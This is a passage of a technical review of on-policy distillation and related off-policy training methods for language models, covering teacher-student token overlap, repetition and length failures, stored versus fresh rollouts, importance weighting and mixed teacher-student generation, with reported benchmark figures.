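The ratio ignores order and probability. In the example, 52 and 42 both count as shared tokens, even though the student gives 52 more probability than 42 and the teacher does the reverse, which is the error that training should fix. In Li and colleagues' experiments, the shared tokens held 97% to 99% of the probability throughout training, so the tokens that joined the overlap later carried very little of it. The rise from 72% to 91% is therefore better understood as a sign that training is working than as the improvement itself, which comes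 mostly from shifting probability among tokens that were already shared.

Two of their experiments suggest fixes for a low overlap ratio. The first is to use the teacher's prompt template. The teacher, JustRL-1.5B, had learned from prompts that asked for the final answer in a box, while the distillation prompts asked for a last line beginning "Answer:". Changing only the template to match the teacher's raised both the overlap ratio and accuracy on all three tests. The second fix is a cold start, in which the student first trains on the teacher's outputs by SFT.

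A higher overlap ratio isn't always better. When Li and colleagues used problems the teacher had seen in its own reinforcement learning, accuracy went up but the overlap ratio went down. The student put more probability on fewer shared tokens, and its entropy dropped a lot, so they recommend mixing in other problems. The ratio is most useful for comparing two possible teachers on the same prompts or noticing early that a run has stalled. It may also help in choosing between fresh and stored rollouts. Li and colleagues have added it to verl, an open library for this kind of training, so many developers can log it without writing code.

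### Early and late tokens

If the teacher's feedback gets worse as the student's answer goes on, the student should learn most from the first part of each answer. *On the Position Bias of On-Policy Distillation* tests this by training a 0.6B student on only part of each of its answers. Training on the first 30% of tokens worked about as well as training on all of them, while the student learned almost nothing from the last 30%. Worse feedback on the late tokens could explain this, but it could also be that the early tokens determine how the student approaches the problem and the late ones often just carry out that approach, so even perfect feedback on the late tokens would change little.

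Li and colleagues found evidence that late tokens can harm training. They trained the same student with six limits on answer length. Limits of 3,000 and 7,000 tokens gave the best results, while limits of 500 and 1,000 gave the student too little to learn from. With limits of 10,000 and 15,000, training became unstable after a while. The overlap ratio fell suddenly, and entropy and gradient size spiked. In the 15,000-token run, high entropy appeared first at the end of the answers and then spread towards the beginning. A developer who records entropy by position can see this before accuracy falls.

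The simplest remedy is to stop each rollout early. *Are Full Rollouts Necessary for On-Policy Distillation?* (2026) generates and trains on only the first *H* tokens, which reduces compute roughly in proportion. This is possible because OPD scores every token. *Does On-Policy Distillation Need to Complete Every Rollout?* (2026) instead stops each rollout at a random point and gives late tokens more weight to make up for the missing ones. With a limit of 8,192 tokens and a uniformly random stopping point, the last token would appear once in 8,192 rollouts and need a weight of 8,192, which could ruin an update. The method therefore rounds each stopping point up to the end of a block. With blocks of 1,024 tokens, the largest weight is 8, and rollouts that would have reached the limit average 56% of their full length.

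Random stopping preserves the influence of late tokens on average, which makes sense if they are useful but take a lot of compute. If the teacher's feedback on them is poor, it makes sense to remove them with a fixed cut-off. Li and colleagues' results favour the cut-off for long reasoning, at least with students of this size.

A softer option is to keep every token but give the early ones more weight. *On the Position Bias of On-Policy Distillation* uses the gap $A_k = \log(\pi_T/\pi_S)$ at each token the student wrote:

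$$w_t = 1 + \gamma\left(1 - \frac{\sum_{k<t}|A_k|}{\sum_{k<T}|A_k|}\right), \qquad \gamma = 0.5$$

The weight starts at 1.5 and falls to 1, falling fastest where the two models disagree. If the gaps between the models over the first four tokens of a five-token answer are 0, 0, 3 and 1, the weights are 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.125 and 1. With a 30B teacher, a 4B student's average over five mathematics and coding tests rose from 55.3 to 57.1. The early gains were larger, and after 10 steps the student scored 49.3% on AIME 2025, compared with 42.4% for ordinary OPD.

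In a separate comparison on AIME 2025, these weights improved the score by 5.6 points, while weights that declined in a straight line improved it by less than 1 point. This would be good evidence for following the disagreement instead of the position, but it isn't clear which student the comparison describes. The paper says it was the 0.6B model and gives a score of 43.3% for ordinary OPD, but the same model scores 17% to 18% in the main results, so either the model size or one of the scores must be a mistake.

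### Longer answers and repetition

One failure is a sudden growth in the length of the student's outputs. *Demystifying OPD* (Luo, Chuang and colleagues, 2026) reports this for three student-teacher pairs. Training went well at first, but then, within about 30 steps, nearly all rollouts were hitting the length limit and accuracy on MATH500 collapsed. Between 30% and 60% of rollouts now ended in heavy repetition. Luo and colleagues counted a rollout as repetitive if its last 10,000 characters compressed to less than a tenth of their size.

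A student can raise its reward by repeating itself, because a loop is easy to predict. Suppose the student has written the same sentence three times and gives the next token of a fourth copy a probability of 0.90, while a larger teacher gives it 0.99. The token's reward, which is the log of the teacher's probability divided by the student's, is then about +0.1, while the average token's reward is below zero. Luo and colleagues found that repeated tokens scored 4 to 9 times as high as others. These tokens were rare at first and had little effect, but each update made loops more likely, so the next batch contained more repeated tokens. Using the full gradient would not help, because it would credit the token that started the loop with all the small rewards that followed.

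The teacher does little to break the loop. *Mismatch Matters* (2026) cut off student answers 200 tokens after a loop had begun and had the teacher, Qwen3-8B, continue them. The teacher kept the loop going in 93% of cases. It used greedy decoding, which is especially prone to loops, so the figure might be lower with sampling. In *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation*, Fu, Huang and colleagues (2026) also find that the teacher agrees with the student on repeated text, and on reasoning that keeps starting again.

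Luo and colleagues' remedy, Stable-OPD, adds a KL penalty that keeps the student close to its starting point and includes complete solutions by DeepSeek-R1 in each batch alongside the student's rollouts. For a 1.5B student, the average over six mathematics tests was 28.0% with ordinary OPD, 29.7% with the penalty alone and 35.7% with both. The loops did not return in one setting and came later and more mildly in another. But R1 is much stronger than the 7B teacher, so some of the 6-point gain from adding its solutions may be ordinary learning from better text. Plain SFT on a larger set of these solutions scored 31.9%.

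Excessive self-correction is a milder form of the problem. In *When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?*, Zhao and colleagues counted words such as "wait", "hmm" and "actually" in training rollouts. Under OPD, the rollouts grew longer and denser with these words, passing the teacher's own level on both measures. One plausible reason is that the student's text contains more mistakes than the teacher's, so the teacher gives "wait" a high probability more often there than in its own text. Zhao and colleagues contrast this with stored rollouts from the initial student, but those were fixed text that could not change, so the comparison doesn't show whether a student trained on stored text also becomes long-winded.

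### Mismatched end markers

Mismatched end-of-answer tokens can also make answers longer. A base model and a chat model from the same family often use different ones. Suppose that at the end of a finished answer, the student gives its own end token a probability of 0.9, while the teacher gives that token 0.001 and a different end token 0.95. Both models put most of their probability on ending the answer, but the teacher-to-student log-probability ratio for the student's token is −6.8, so training makes the student less likely to stop.

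*When EOS Tokens Disagree* (2026) identifies this as a major cause of growing length. Adding the two markers' probabilities before comparing the models brought the length back to the teacher's level. In the example, the ratio becomes +0.06. Setting the generation program to stop at either marker did not help, because the loss still penalised the student for stopping.

Fu and colleagues left problematic special tokens out of the loss, which raised a 7B student's average over five tests from 36.4% to 40.7%. Most of that gain came from AIME 2024, where the student solved 8 of 30 problems instead of 3. Scores on the other four tests rose by about 1 point on average. They also compared the student and teacher over the teacher's most likely tokens instead of the sampled one, and kept the student from sampling very unlikely tokens in its rollouts. Accuracy on AIME 2024 over 32 attempts was 20.4%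 with ordinary OPD, 17.7% with the first of these two changes alone, and 23.6% with both.

*SimpleOPD* (2026) reports similar trouble in two newer and larger models, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and Intern-S2-Preview, with rapidly growing length, truncation and repetition. It proposes leaving out special tokens and penalising distance from the original student. Intern-S2-Preview's scores rose modestly at first even as its answers degenerated, so measuring only accuracy can miss the problem for a time.

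### Clipping the teacher's signal

Wang, Wang and colleagues trace some changes in answer length to averaging. Many programs divide an answer's total score by its number of tokens, so a student can raise its average by adding filler. If 500 tokens of wrong reasoning have a total score of −50, the average is −0.1, and adding 1,500 tokens of filler that score zero raises it to −0.025. A student can also raise its average by writing a safe opening, such as "We are given the problem", and stopping before the difficult part. The researchers saw one student's answers grow until they reached the length limit and another's shrink to a few words, while the average score rose and accuracy fell.

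The averaging can only be part of the explanation. In ordinary OPD, each token's update depends on its own score, so filler that scores zero is not rewarded. But the averaging does weaken the penalty on each token of a long wrong answer compared with a short one. Dividing by the number of tokens in the whole batch instead, as Gan and colleagues do, removes that difference.

The paper's remedies limit the size of each token's score. Hard clipping sets a cap. With a cap of 2, the −3.9 for writing 52 in the earlier example would become −2. Log compression shrinks large scores more smoothly. A function such as sign(*a*) · ln(1 + |*a*|) would turn −3.9 into −1.6. The paper reports that these changes stabilise training and outperform both ordinary OPD and RLVR over seven tests. They "eliminate" the length problem according to one version of its abstract, and "alleviate" it according to another.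 They don't compensate for a bad teacher, since the student that stayed near 2% on AIME 2025 had trained with clipping.

A cap can also be too tight, in which case clipping can remove the signal along with the noise. *DualOPSD* (2026) studies self-distillation, in which a single model serves as both student and teacher, and trains the teacher as well. Capping each token's contribution to the teacher's loss at one millionth or less lowered average accuracy from 29.6% to 17.8% and gave the shortest answers. This limit is far tighter than a cap of 2 on a log ratio, and it applies to a different update.

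The table lists the signs to look for. End markers and prompt templates are worth checking first, because neither requires a training run.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The loss falls and so does accuracy | Too many problems that the student can't solve, or a teacher that favours wrong answers | Add easier problems; discard answers that the teacher misjudges |
| The overlap ratio stays flat | A teacher that reasons differently or has nothing new to teach | Use the teacher's prompt template; try a cold start or another teacher |
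| The student loses earlier gains | A teacher that lacks the student's latest training | Change the teacher |
| Entropy rises at the end of long answers | Poor advice on late tokens | Shorten rollouts; give early tokens more weight |
| Answers grow steadily longer | Different end markers | Combine the markers' probabilities in the loss |
| Truncation and repetition jump within a few dozen steps | Loops that the teacher rewards | Penalise distance from the original student; add complete solutions |
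| Answers shrink to a few words | High scores for safe openings | Clip or compress the scores |

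## How recent the student's outputs need to be

Stored rollouts take less compute than fresh ones, and they can't grow longer or fall into loops during training, as fresh ones sometimes do. But the student gradually stops making the mistakes they contain.

### One set of rollouts for the whole run

In *When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?*, Zhao and colleagues test the extreme case, in which all the answers come from the initial student, and call it Semi-OPD. The teacher scores the stored answers once, so it doesn't have to run during training. In the main comparison, Semi-OPD and ordinary OPD used the same prompts in the same order, the same loss and the same limit on answer length. They differed only in which version of the student wrote the answers.

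Semi-OPD had the higher average score across four sets of competition problems in 14 of 17 student–teacher pairs. At the last step, its largest lead was 13.1 points and its largest deficit was 2.6. The table shows two pairs with very different initial overlap ratios (here with *k* = 64).

| | Qwen3-1.7B, taught by Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Nemotron-Cascade-2, taught by its mathematics specialist |
|---|---|---|
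| Initial overlap | 62.5% | 89.3% |
| Student before distillation | 9.0 | 67.1 |
| OPD | 26.2 | 74.1 |
| Semi-OPD | 39.8 | 74.1 |
| Teacher | 47.5 | 74.4 |
| GPU-hours for 100 steps, OPD | 56.8 | 301.4 |
| GPU-hours for 100 steps, Semi-OPD | 5.0 | 66.4 |

The first pair gives the largest speed-up in the paper, 11.4 times, but it overstates the benefit of stored text because OPD's rollouts could run to 16,384 tokens while the stored ones stopped at 4,096. With both limited to 4,096 tokens, Semi-OPD was 2.3 times as fast and led by 9.5 points at the last step. The second pair had equal limits, so its speed-up of 4.5 times is a fairer estimate for long reasoning.

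Across the 17 pairs, Semi-OPD's lead, averaged over the run, had a correlation of −0.73 with the initial overlap. Part of this may reflect differences between model families. Among the 11 pairs with Qwen3 students, the published figures give a correlation of only about −0.55, and the pair with the lowest overlap of all had a fairly modest gain. In the nine pairs with an overlap below 65%, Semi-OPD's average lead was 1.5 to 7.6 points. In the eight pairs above 69%, the two methods were within 1.4 points of each other, so the difference in compute matters more there than the difference in accuracy.

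### Why resampling can hurt

Zhao and colleagues argue that good training text has to be close to what both the student and the teacher would write. It needs to resemble the student's writing to include the mistakes the student really makes, and the teacher's because the teacher gives better feedback on text like its own. Resampling keeps the text close to the student's but can move it further from the teacher's.

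The length of the rollouts fits this explanation. In 15 of the 16 pairs they tracked, OPD's rollouts ended up longer than the stored ones, by 7% to 113%. OPD's rollouts became shorter only for R1-Distill-1.5B with JustRL-1.5B as its teacher, which was also the pair where OPD had its largest average lead.

Switching methods partway through training gives more direct evidence. When Zhao and colleagues switched low-overlap students from Semi-OPD to OPD, accuracy fell to about the level that OPD reaches from scratch. The same switch improved accuracy in a pair with 86.8% overlap. Resampling itself therefore seems to cause the loss in the low-overlap pairs.

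Their measurements of the teacher's feedback are less convincing. In Semi-OPD, the teacher gave more probability than the student did to a larger share of the training tokens. But some of that difference is automatic, because a student gives high probability to tokens it has just sampled and may now give less to tokens it wrote long ago.

When Zhao and colleagues replaced the initial student's stored answers with the teacher's and changed nothing else, accuracy was lower in both pairs they tested. This supports using the student's own text, but the loss was an estimate of reverse KL meant for student-written tokens, so the teacher's text might have done better with forward KL or ordinary SFT.

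They also trained on only the first quarter, half or three-quarters of each stored answer, adding answers to keep the total number of tokens the same. Complete answers gave the highest accuracy, and the first quarter was clearly worse. This appears to conflict with the earlier result that the first 30% of each fresh rollout is enough. The results may differ because stored answers don't get longer during training, so the teacher's feedback on their later parts stays useful.

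All the training prompts were mathematics problems, although one student also improved more on coding tests with Semi-OPD than with OPD. Sixteen of the 17 students were Qwen models, counting those that DeepSeek-AI had fine-tuned. The scores in the table come from the first 100 training steps, so they are weak evidence about longer runs, in which a student's outputs have more time to change from its first answers.

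### Lightning OPD and weak initial students

Semi-OPD did worse than OPD when the student was a base model, whose first answers were too poor to learn much from. *Lightning OPD* (Wu, Han and Cai, 2026) avoids this problem by first running SFT on the teacher's answers. It then stores one rollout per prompt from the resulting student, along with the teacher's probabilities. The table gives average accuracy on three mathematics tests and two coding tests.

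| Student | Method | Mathematics | Coding | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | SFT only | 47.6% | 32.6% | – |
| | then OPD | 54.4% | 41.8% | 72 |
| | then Lightning OPD | 55.4% | 41.5% | 20 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | SFT only | 50.8% | 40.8% | – |
| | then OPD | 55.6% | 44.2% | 120 |
| | then Lightning OPD | 57.0% | 46.7% | 30 |

The breakdown of the GPU-hours covers writing the rollouts, scoring them and training on them, but not the SFT stage.

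Wu and colleagues also prove that the updates from stored and fresh rollouts stay close while the student remains near its starting point. This theorem is weaker evidence than the test scores because it measures the student's distance from that point over whole outputs. During training, the student gave the stored tokens about 94% of their initial probability on average. This is a small change for one token, but the changes multiply across an output, and 0.94 to the power of 1,000 is about 10⁻²⁷.

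Their main advice is to use the same teacher for SFT and distillation. When they ran SFT on text from Qwen3-32B and then distilled from QwQ-32B, the 8B student's AIME 2024 score was lower than when they used Qwen3-32B for both stages, by 6.8 points with stored rollouts and 3.7 points with fresh ones. Some of this gap comes from QwQ being a less effective teacher here, since using QwQ for both stages with fresh rollouts also lowered the score by 2 points.

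A student that already writes well doesn't need the SFT stage. Zhao and colleagues added it for two instruction-tuned students, and both were less accurate than with Semi-OPD alone.

Ai, Lin and colleagues (2026) report more mixed results in *Trajectory Learnability for Offline On-Policy Distillation with Imperfect Teachers*. A 1.7B student averaged 20.1% on three mathematics tests with Lightning OPD and 17.6% with OPD, but on two coding tests it averaged 8.0% with Lightning OPD and 10.4% with OPD. They also point out that a stored dataset repeats any bad advice from the teacher throughout training. To address this, they first train the student only on problems the teacher solved. Then, among the stored answers to problems the teacher failed, they give more weight to those that this training made more likely. For a 4B student, this raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 66.4% to 69.1%.

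### Generating and training at the same time

Many runs fall between these extremes and use rollouts that are a few updates old. This saves time, because otherwise a few long answers can hold up a whole batch. Piché, Kamalloo and colleagues (2025) found in *PipelineRL* that when a GPU ran a 7B model, the tokens it produced per second rose almost in proportion to the number of answers it generated at once, up to 128. Most of the GPU's capacity therefore goes unused while it finishes the last few answers.

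Developers can have the model write at once enough answers for several updates, or they can run generation and training at the same time on separate processors. In both cases, the model has changed by the time it learns from an answer.

Importance weights correct for this by multiplying each sample's contribution by the current model's probability for it, divided by the old model's. Suppose the old student completed "3 × 14 =" with 52 50% of the time and with 42 40% of the time, while the current student gives 52 20% of the time and 42 70% of the time. The table shows how the weights change the contributions of 100 old samples.

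| Token | Old samples | Weight | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 50 | 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4 | 20 |
| 42 | 40 | 0.7 / 0.4 = 1.75 | 70 |

The remaining 10 samples keep a weight of 1, and the weighted counts match what the current student would write. Weighting adds noise, because fewer samples now have most of the influence. A standard measure of this effect is the effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. Here it is about 71, so the 100 old samples are about as informative as 71 fresh ones.

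The exact weight of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' weights. If each of 1,000 tokens has a weight of 1.01, the product is about 21,000, and one answer can dominate an update. Most programs therefore weight each token separately and cap large weights. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a separate token weight corrects the choice of the next token but not how often the prefix before it occurs. In the example, the weight reduces the influence of the token 52, but the tokens after it still appear in the data as often as before.

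### Stale rollouts in distillation

Kang, Galim and colleagues (2026), in *AsyncOPD*, tested how old rollouts affect distillation by training a 4B student on its own outputs from 0 to 128 batches earlier. Each batch provided four updates. With fresh outputs, reverse KL gave higher accuracy than forward KL, but it lost accuracy faster as the outputs got older and eventually fell behind. Reverse KL weights each token by the student's current probability, so it is more sensitive to changes in the student.

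The best correction for reverse KL was to recalculate the log-probability ratio with the current student and apply the importance weight without a cap. A top-*k* loss was harder to correct because some tokens had entered the student's top *k* since the teacher scored the text, and there were no teacher probabilities for them. Kang and colleagues therefore recommend sampling several possible next tokens at each position and having the teacher score them all.

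These results seem to contradict Semi-OPD, which uses the oldest possible text and no importance weights. At least part of the difference comes from the choice of student. Kang and colleagues started from a base model, and Zhao and colleagues also found that initial rollouts from a base model were a poor substitute for fresh ones. The age of the text probably matters less than the ability of the student that generated it.

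Kang and colleagues used a queue of only about four batches and trained on 1.6 to 3.8 times as many tokens per second as a program that waited for fresh text, with similar final accuracy. A short delay is therefore a reasonable default even for a developer who wants nearly on-policy data.

### PipelineRL

In PipelineRL, the generation program pauses briefly after each update, loads the new weights and continues the unfinished answers. If eight updates happen while the model writes an answer, the first tokens are about eight updates old when the answer is finished, and the last tokens are almost new.

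Piché and colleagues trained a 7B Qwen2.5 model on 17,000 mathematics problems with 128 GPUs. PipelineRL reached the same reward about twice as fast as a run that alternated between generating enough answers for 32 updates and training on them. This speedup is approximate because the researchers simulated the alternating runs and partly estimated their speed. An alternating run that generated enough answers for 64 updates at a time became unstable. PipelineRL's oldest tokens lagged further behind the current model than those of any stable alternating run, but its effective sample size was similar to that of an alternating run with answers for eight updates.

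*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), a larger study, reports that PipelineRL worked equally well with maximum lags of four and eight updates. It also found that performance levelled off at a higher point with PipelineRL than with alternating phases, and attributes this to fresher data. In *Apriel-Reasoner*, Pardinas, Kamalloo and colleagues (2026) used PipelineRL to train a 15B model on five kinds of task, with half of their 64 GPUs generating answers and the other half training.

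### Reinforcement learning on much older data

Policy-gradient methods need importance weights because their update assumes that the current model wrote the answer. Ritter, Oertell and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL*, avoid this assumption by giving each answer a fixed target. Their method, OAPL, minimises

$$\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)} - \big[r(x,y) - \hat V(x)\big]\right)^2, \qquad \hat V(x) = \beta \log \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} e^{r(x,y_i)/\beta}$$

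Here μ is the older model that wrote the *G* answers to prompt *x*, π is the current model, *r* is the reward and β controls how far π may move from μ. Suppose one of four answers is right and earns a reward of 1, the others earn 0, and β is 1. Then $\hat V$ is 0.36, and the loss is lowest when the right answer is 1.9 times as likely as it was under μ and each wrong answer is 0.7 times as likely. Once the model reaches these ratios, training on the old answers no longer changes it. The target is the same whichever model wrote the answers, so the method needs no importance weights.

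Ritter and colleagues compared OAPL with GRPO, a widely used RLVR algorithm that scores each answer relative to other answers to the same prompt. They used each algorithm to train a 4B Qwen3 model on mathematics. GRPO used importance weights and data that were at most one update old, while OAPL refreshed the model generating its data only every 50 updates. The OAPL-trained model scored higher on all three competition benchmarks and kept more variety in its answers. OAPL training also remained stable with a refresh every 100 updates.

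In a coding experiment, the lag was about 400 updates. OAPL matched or slightly beat DeepCoder, a model trained with a version of GRPO, with about 200,000 generated answers instead of 650,000. The comparison slightly favours OAPL, because Ritter and colleagues reported the best of four OAPL checkpoints and couldn't reproduce DeepCoder's published score.

The experiments show that reinforcement learning can work well on old data, but not that old data are better than new, because OAPL and GRPO also use different losses. Running OAPL with fresh answers at every update would separate the effect of the data's age from the effect of the loss.

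### When the software gives two different probabilities

A model's data can be off-policy even if its weights haven't changed. Most developers generate text with one program, such as vLLM, and train with another, such as FSDP or Megatron. The two programs do the same calculation in different orders or with different rounding, so they can assign different probabilities to the same token. The differences are usually tiny, but a few can be large.

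*LongCat-Next* (2026) reports that during reinforcement learning, some answers contained a token with a probability above 0.4 in the generation program but as little as 0.01 in the training program. The other tokens in the same answer differed by only about 0.001 on average. The training program therefore received a token that it calculated the model would almost never write. The developers linked collapses in training to answers with just one or a few such tokens, and removed them with strict filters.

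A developer can check for this by comparing the two log-probabilities of each sampled token, as *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) does. For probabilities of 0.4 and 0.01, the gap is −3.7. An average over the whole answer could hide a gap like this at a single token, so the largest gap is worth recording too.

*On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists two causes of mismatch that are unrelated to rounding and easy to fix. The generation program may sample from a shortened list of likely tokens but report probabilities from the full list. Reporting the probabilities actually used for sampling fixes this. The training program may also split the text into different tokens from the ones generated, which can be prevented by passing it the original token IDs instead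 of the text.

The remaining numerical gap is harder to remove. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a system in which generation and training share one engine and one set of weights. The two stages still use different low-level routines, which leave a small gap, so the system calculates the final token scores at higher precision in both. Capped importance weights can correct part of the gap that is left.

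Researchers disagree about whether the gap grows during training. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* treats the numerical part as roughly constant and attributes the gap's growth to the age of the weights. *Beyond Precision* (2026) reports that the gap grows along with noise in the gradients, and that lowering the learning rate when answers suddenly become longer keeps the gap under control. Measuring the gap on identical weights at several points in a run would show which account applies.

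## Mixing teacher and student text in distillation

Stored student text is one compromise between teacher text and fresh rollouts. Another is to have both the teacher and the student generate text. They can alternate within an answer, generate separate answers, divide up the steps of an agent's task, or take turns generating most of the text over the course of training.

### Scheduled sampling

Scheduled sampling, the oldest of these methods, mixes a reference text with the model's own tokens. It has no teacher model. At each position of a training example, the program does the following:

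1. It adds to the loss the negative log-probability that the model gives to the reference token after the current prefix.
2. It samples a token from the model at the same position.
3. It extends the prefix with the reference token with probability *p*, and otherwise with the model's token.

Bengio and colleagues start with *p* near 1, because a new model's samples are almost random, and lower it during training. They suggest three schedules: a straight line down to a chosen minimum, an exponential decay $k^i$ at update *i*, and an inverse sigmoid:

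$$p_i = \frac{k}{k + e^{i/k}}$$

With *k* = 1,000, the last schedule keeps *p* above 0.98 for the first 3,000 updates, then lowers it to 0.5 by about 6,900 and 0.11 by 9,000. Sampling added no noticeable training time for the recurrent networks, which already read one token at a time. With sampling, a transformer would lose the parallel processing that makes teacher forcing fast.

Scheduled sampling improved captioning, and it also raised the F1 score for parsing sentences into grammatical trees from 86.5 to 88.1. In the speech experiment, the error rate fell from 46% to about 35% with schedules that ended with only the model's own labels, but only to 42% with one that still used true labels half the time at the end.

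Some of the captioning gain came from noise in the prefix rather than practice on the model's own text. When Bengio and colleagues inserted random words instead of the model's samples, BLEU-4 rose by 0.4 points, compared with 1.8 for scheduled sampling. On CIDEr, another caption score, random words gave about half the gain of scheduled sampling. Choosing between the reference words and the model's own once per caption, instead of at each word, was about as bad as using only the model's own words.

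### Huszár's objection

The earlier complaint about scheduled sampling was that the reference token may not fit a prefix the model wrote. Huszár (2015), in *How (not) to Train your Generative Model*, showed that this makes the training objective itself wrong. For outputs of two tokens, with *P* as the true distribution and *Q* as the model's, the method minimises

$$\mathrm{KL}(P_1 \| Q_1) + p\,\mathbb{E}_{z \sim P_1}\mathrm{KL}(P_{2|z} \| Q_{2|z}) + (1-p)\,\mathbb{E}_{z \sim Q_1}\mathrm{KL}(P_2 \| Q_{2|z})$$

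The first two terms are ordinary teacher forcing, with the second one scaled down. In the last term, the model wrote the first token *z*, but the target for the second token still comes from a reference text that may have started with a different token. The model therefore learns how common each second token is regardless of the first.

Suppose half the training texts are "New York" and half are "Los Angeles". If a perfect model replaces the first word with its own sample, it writes "New" in half the cases where the reference is "Los Angeles", and is then trained to follow "New" with "Angeles". At *p* = 0.5, the loss is lowest when the model gives "York" a probability of 75% after "New", so a quarter of its outputs are "New Angeles" or "Los York". At *p* = 0, half of its outputs are mismatched in this way. More data doesn't help, because these probabilities minimize the loss.

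Huszár suggests that scheduled sampling teaches a model to rely on a token's position and ignore the words before it. He speculates that the method did well on captions because training stopped before the model reached this solution. His objection is also weaker when the input determines the output. In parsing, a sentence usually has one correct tree, so the right symbol at each position is the same whatever the model wrote earlier. In speech recognition, the sound mostly determines the label. Scheduled sampling helped on both tasks, but they are poor models of open-ended writing.

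Distillation removes the inconsistency because the teacher can compute a new target for the mixed prefix. After "New", the teacher gives "York" nearly all the probability, whether the student or the teacher generated "New". A student that matches the teacher everywhere has zero loss on any mixture of prefixes, so the remaining question is which mixture brings the student closest to the teacher.

### Speculative distillation

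Xu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Speculative Knowledge Distillation*, let the teacher overrule the student while it writes:

1. The student proposes the next five tokens.
2. The teacher scores them in parallel and looks for the first one that is not among its own 25 most likely tokens at that position.
3. If there is one, the program discards it and everything after it, and samples a replacement from the teacher.
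4. The student continues from there. When the text is complete, it learns to match the teacher's probabilities along the whole of it.

The name comes from speculative decoding, which speeds up a large model by having a small one draft its text. That technique's acceptance rule would make the text follow the teacher's distribution exactly, and so make it off-policy. The looser top-25 rule keeps much of the student's text, and keeps more as the student improves.

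The rule is better at keeping text from going off track than at stopping plausible mistakes. In the arithmetic example, the teacher gave 52 a probability of only 0.01, but speculative distillation would keep it because it was still the teacher's second choice after 42.

The table gives results for a Gemma 2B student that learned from a 7B teacher with about 1,000 examples per task. The translation task is Assamese to English, and its scores are from COMET, a measure of translation quality. The last two columns are for a student first trained with SFT on the same examples.

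| Who wrote the training text | Translation | GSM8K | Translation, after SFT | GSM8K, after SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 73.3 | 22.5% | 73.5 | 22.0% |
| The student | 36.1 | 25.3% | 74.6 | 28.8% |
| People or the student, with equal chance (ImitKD) | 74.8 | 26.2% | 74.6 | 26.2% |
| The student, with the teacher's replacements | 75.3 | 29.1% | 75.0 | 29.2% |

The student could barely translate Assamese at first, and training on its own text made it worse. In a similar run with a smaller Qwen student, one training sample repeated "in the past" until it reached the length limit. The teacher's replacements prevented this. Running SFT first also prevented it, and speculative distillation then led on-policy training by only 0.4 points on both tasks. So most of the method's advantage for the first student came from protecting it against a bad start. With a 0.5B Qwen student, speculative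 distillation kept a somewhat larger lead after SFT, scoring 33.4% on GSM8K against 32.2% for on-policy training.

Xu and colleagues also conclude that mixing text from two sources within a sequence works better than mixing whole sequences, since their method beat ImitKD in every test here. But the comparison doesn't isolate the level of mixing, because their method mixes student text with teacher text, while ImitKD mixes it with human-written text.

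### When the teacher should step in, and for how long

A rule based on probability can catch the 52. *CA-OPD* (2026), a method for visual prediction tasks, rejects a student token if the teacher's probability for it is below a floor, and substitutes the teacher's most likely token. With a floor of 0.05, it would replace 52 with 42. The student trains on the replacement as a hard label and, where its own token was kept, on the teacher's full probabilities. *From Dissonance to Orchestration* (2026) averages the disagreement between the two models over a paragraph of reasoning before deciding whether to intervene, so that one odd token isn't enough to trigger it.

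In speculative distillation, the student resumes writing after the teacher replaces a single token. In *Interactive-Policy Distillation with Bidirectional Propose-and-Verify* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the teacher keeps writing until it produces a token among the student's 16 most likely. The method uses reverse KL on the student's tokens and forward KL on the teacher's. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics tests.

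| Student and teacher (Qwen3) | OPD | Speculative | Interactive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, taught by 4B | 28.4% | 28.8% | 30.4% |
| 1.7B, taught by 30B | 27.3% | 28.8% | 30.6% |
| 4B, taught by 8B | 39.1% | 40.8% | 41.4% |
| 4B, taught by 30B | 40.7% | 41.9% | 42.3% |

The 1.7B student learned less from the 30B teacher than from the 4B one with ordinary OPD, but did about equally well with both when trained with interactive distillation. Intervention also made training less sensitive to the choice of problems. When Wu and colleagues switched to a harder set, ordinary OPD's average for the last pair fell by 6.75 points, while the two methods with intervention still performed well.

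Letting the teacher keep control for longer added 1.6 to 1.7 points over speculative distillation for the 1.7B students but only about half a point for the 4B students. One possible reason is that a small student needs more than one good token before it can continue alone. *TISD* (2026) replaced one token in a student's failed answer with the teacher's choice and let the student rewrite everything after it. An 8B student then succeeded in 9.9% of cases, compared with 1.7% when it restarted from its own original token. For a 1.7B student, both figures were 1.5%.

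Taking turns is slow unless the software is built for it. With two separate generation programs, each model has to reprocess the whole prefix whenever it checks the other's tokens. Wu and colleagues wrote a combined program that was 21 to 71 times as fast. With the 30B teacher, their 1.7B student took 60 updates to pass the final score that ordinary OPD reached after 279. It therefore needed fewer training examples, but not necessarily less time.

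### Whether the teacher's words are what helps

These gains don't prove that the student benefits from reading or copying the teacher's insertions. Intervention also produces tidier rollouts, and there are simpler ways to get those. In *Pass the Baton* (2026), the teacher temporarily takes over when an answer seems to be failing. With a 1.7B student and a 4B teacher, this method, Relay-OPD, raised the average on eight mathematics tests from 41.2% to between 43.1% and 47.1%, depending on the settings. Zhao and colleagues list its scores beside those of simpler methods for the same two models, on four of those tests:

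| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| OPD, rollouts of up to 16,384 tokens | 26.2% |
| Speculative distillation | 28.2% |
| OPD, rollouts of up to 4,096 tokens | 30.7% |
| Relay-OPD | 32.7% |
| Semi-OPD, stored rollouts from the initial student | 39.8% |

Shortening the rollouts produced most of Relay-OPD's gain, and Semi-OPD, which uses no teacher text, did much better in one thirty-fifth of Relay-OPD's training time. In the Nemotron pair with 89% overlap, Relay-OPD scored 73.6% and ordinary OPD scored 74.1%, so there was no lost performance for the teacher to recover.

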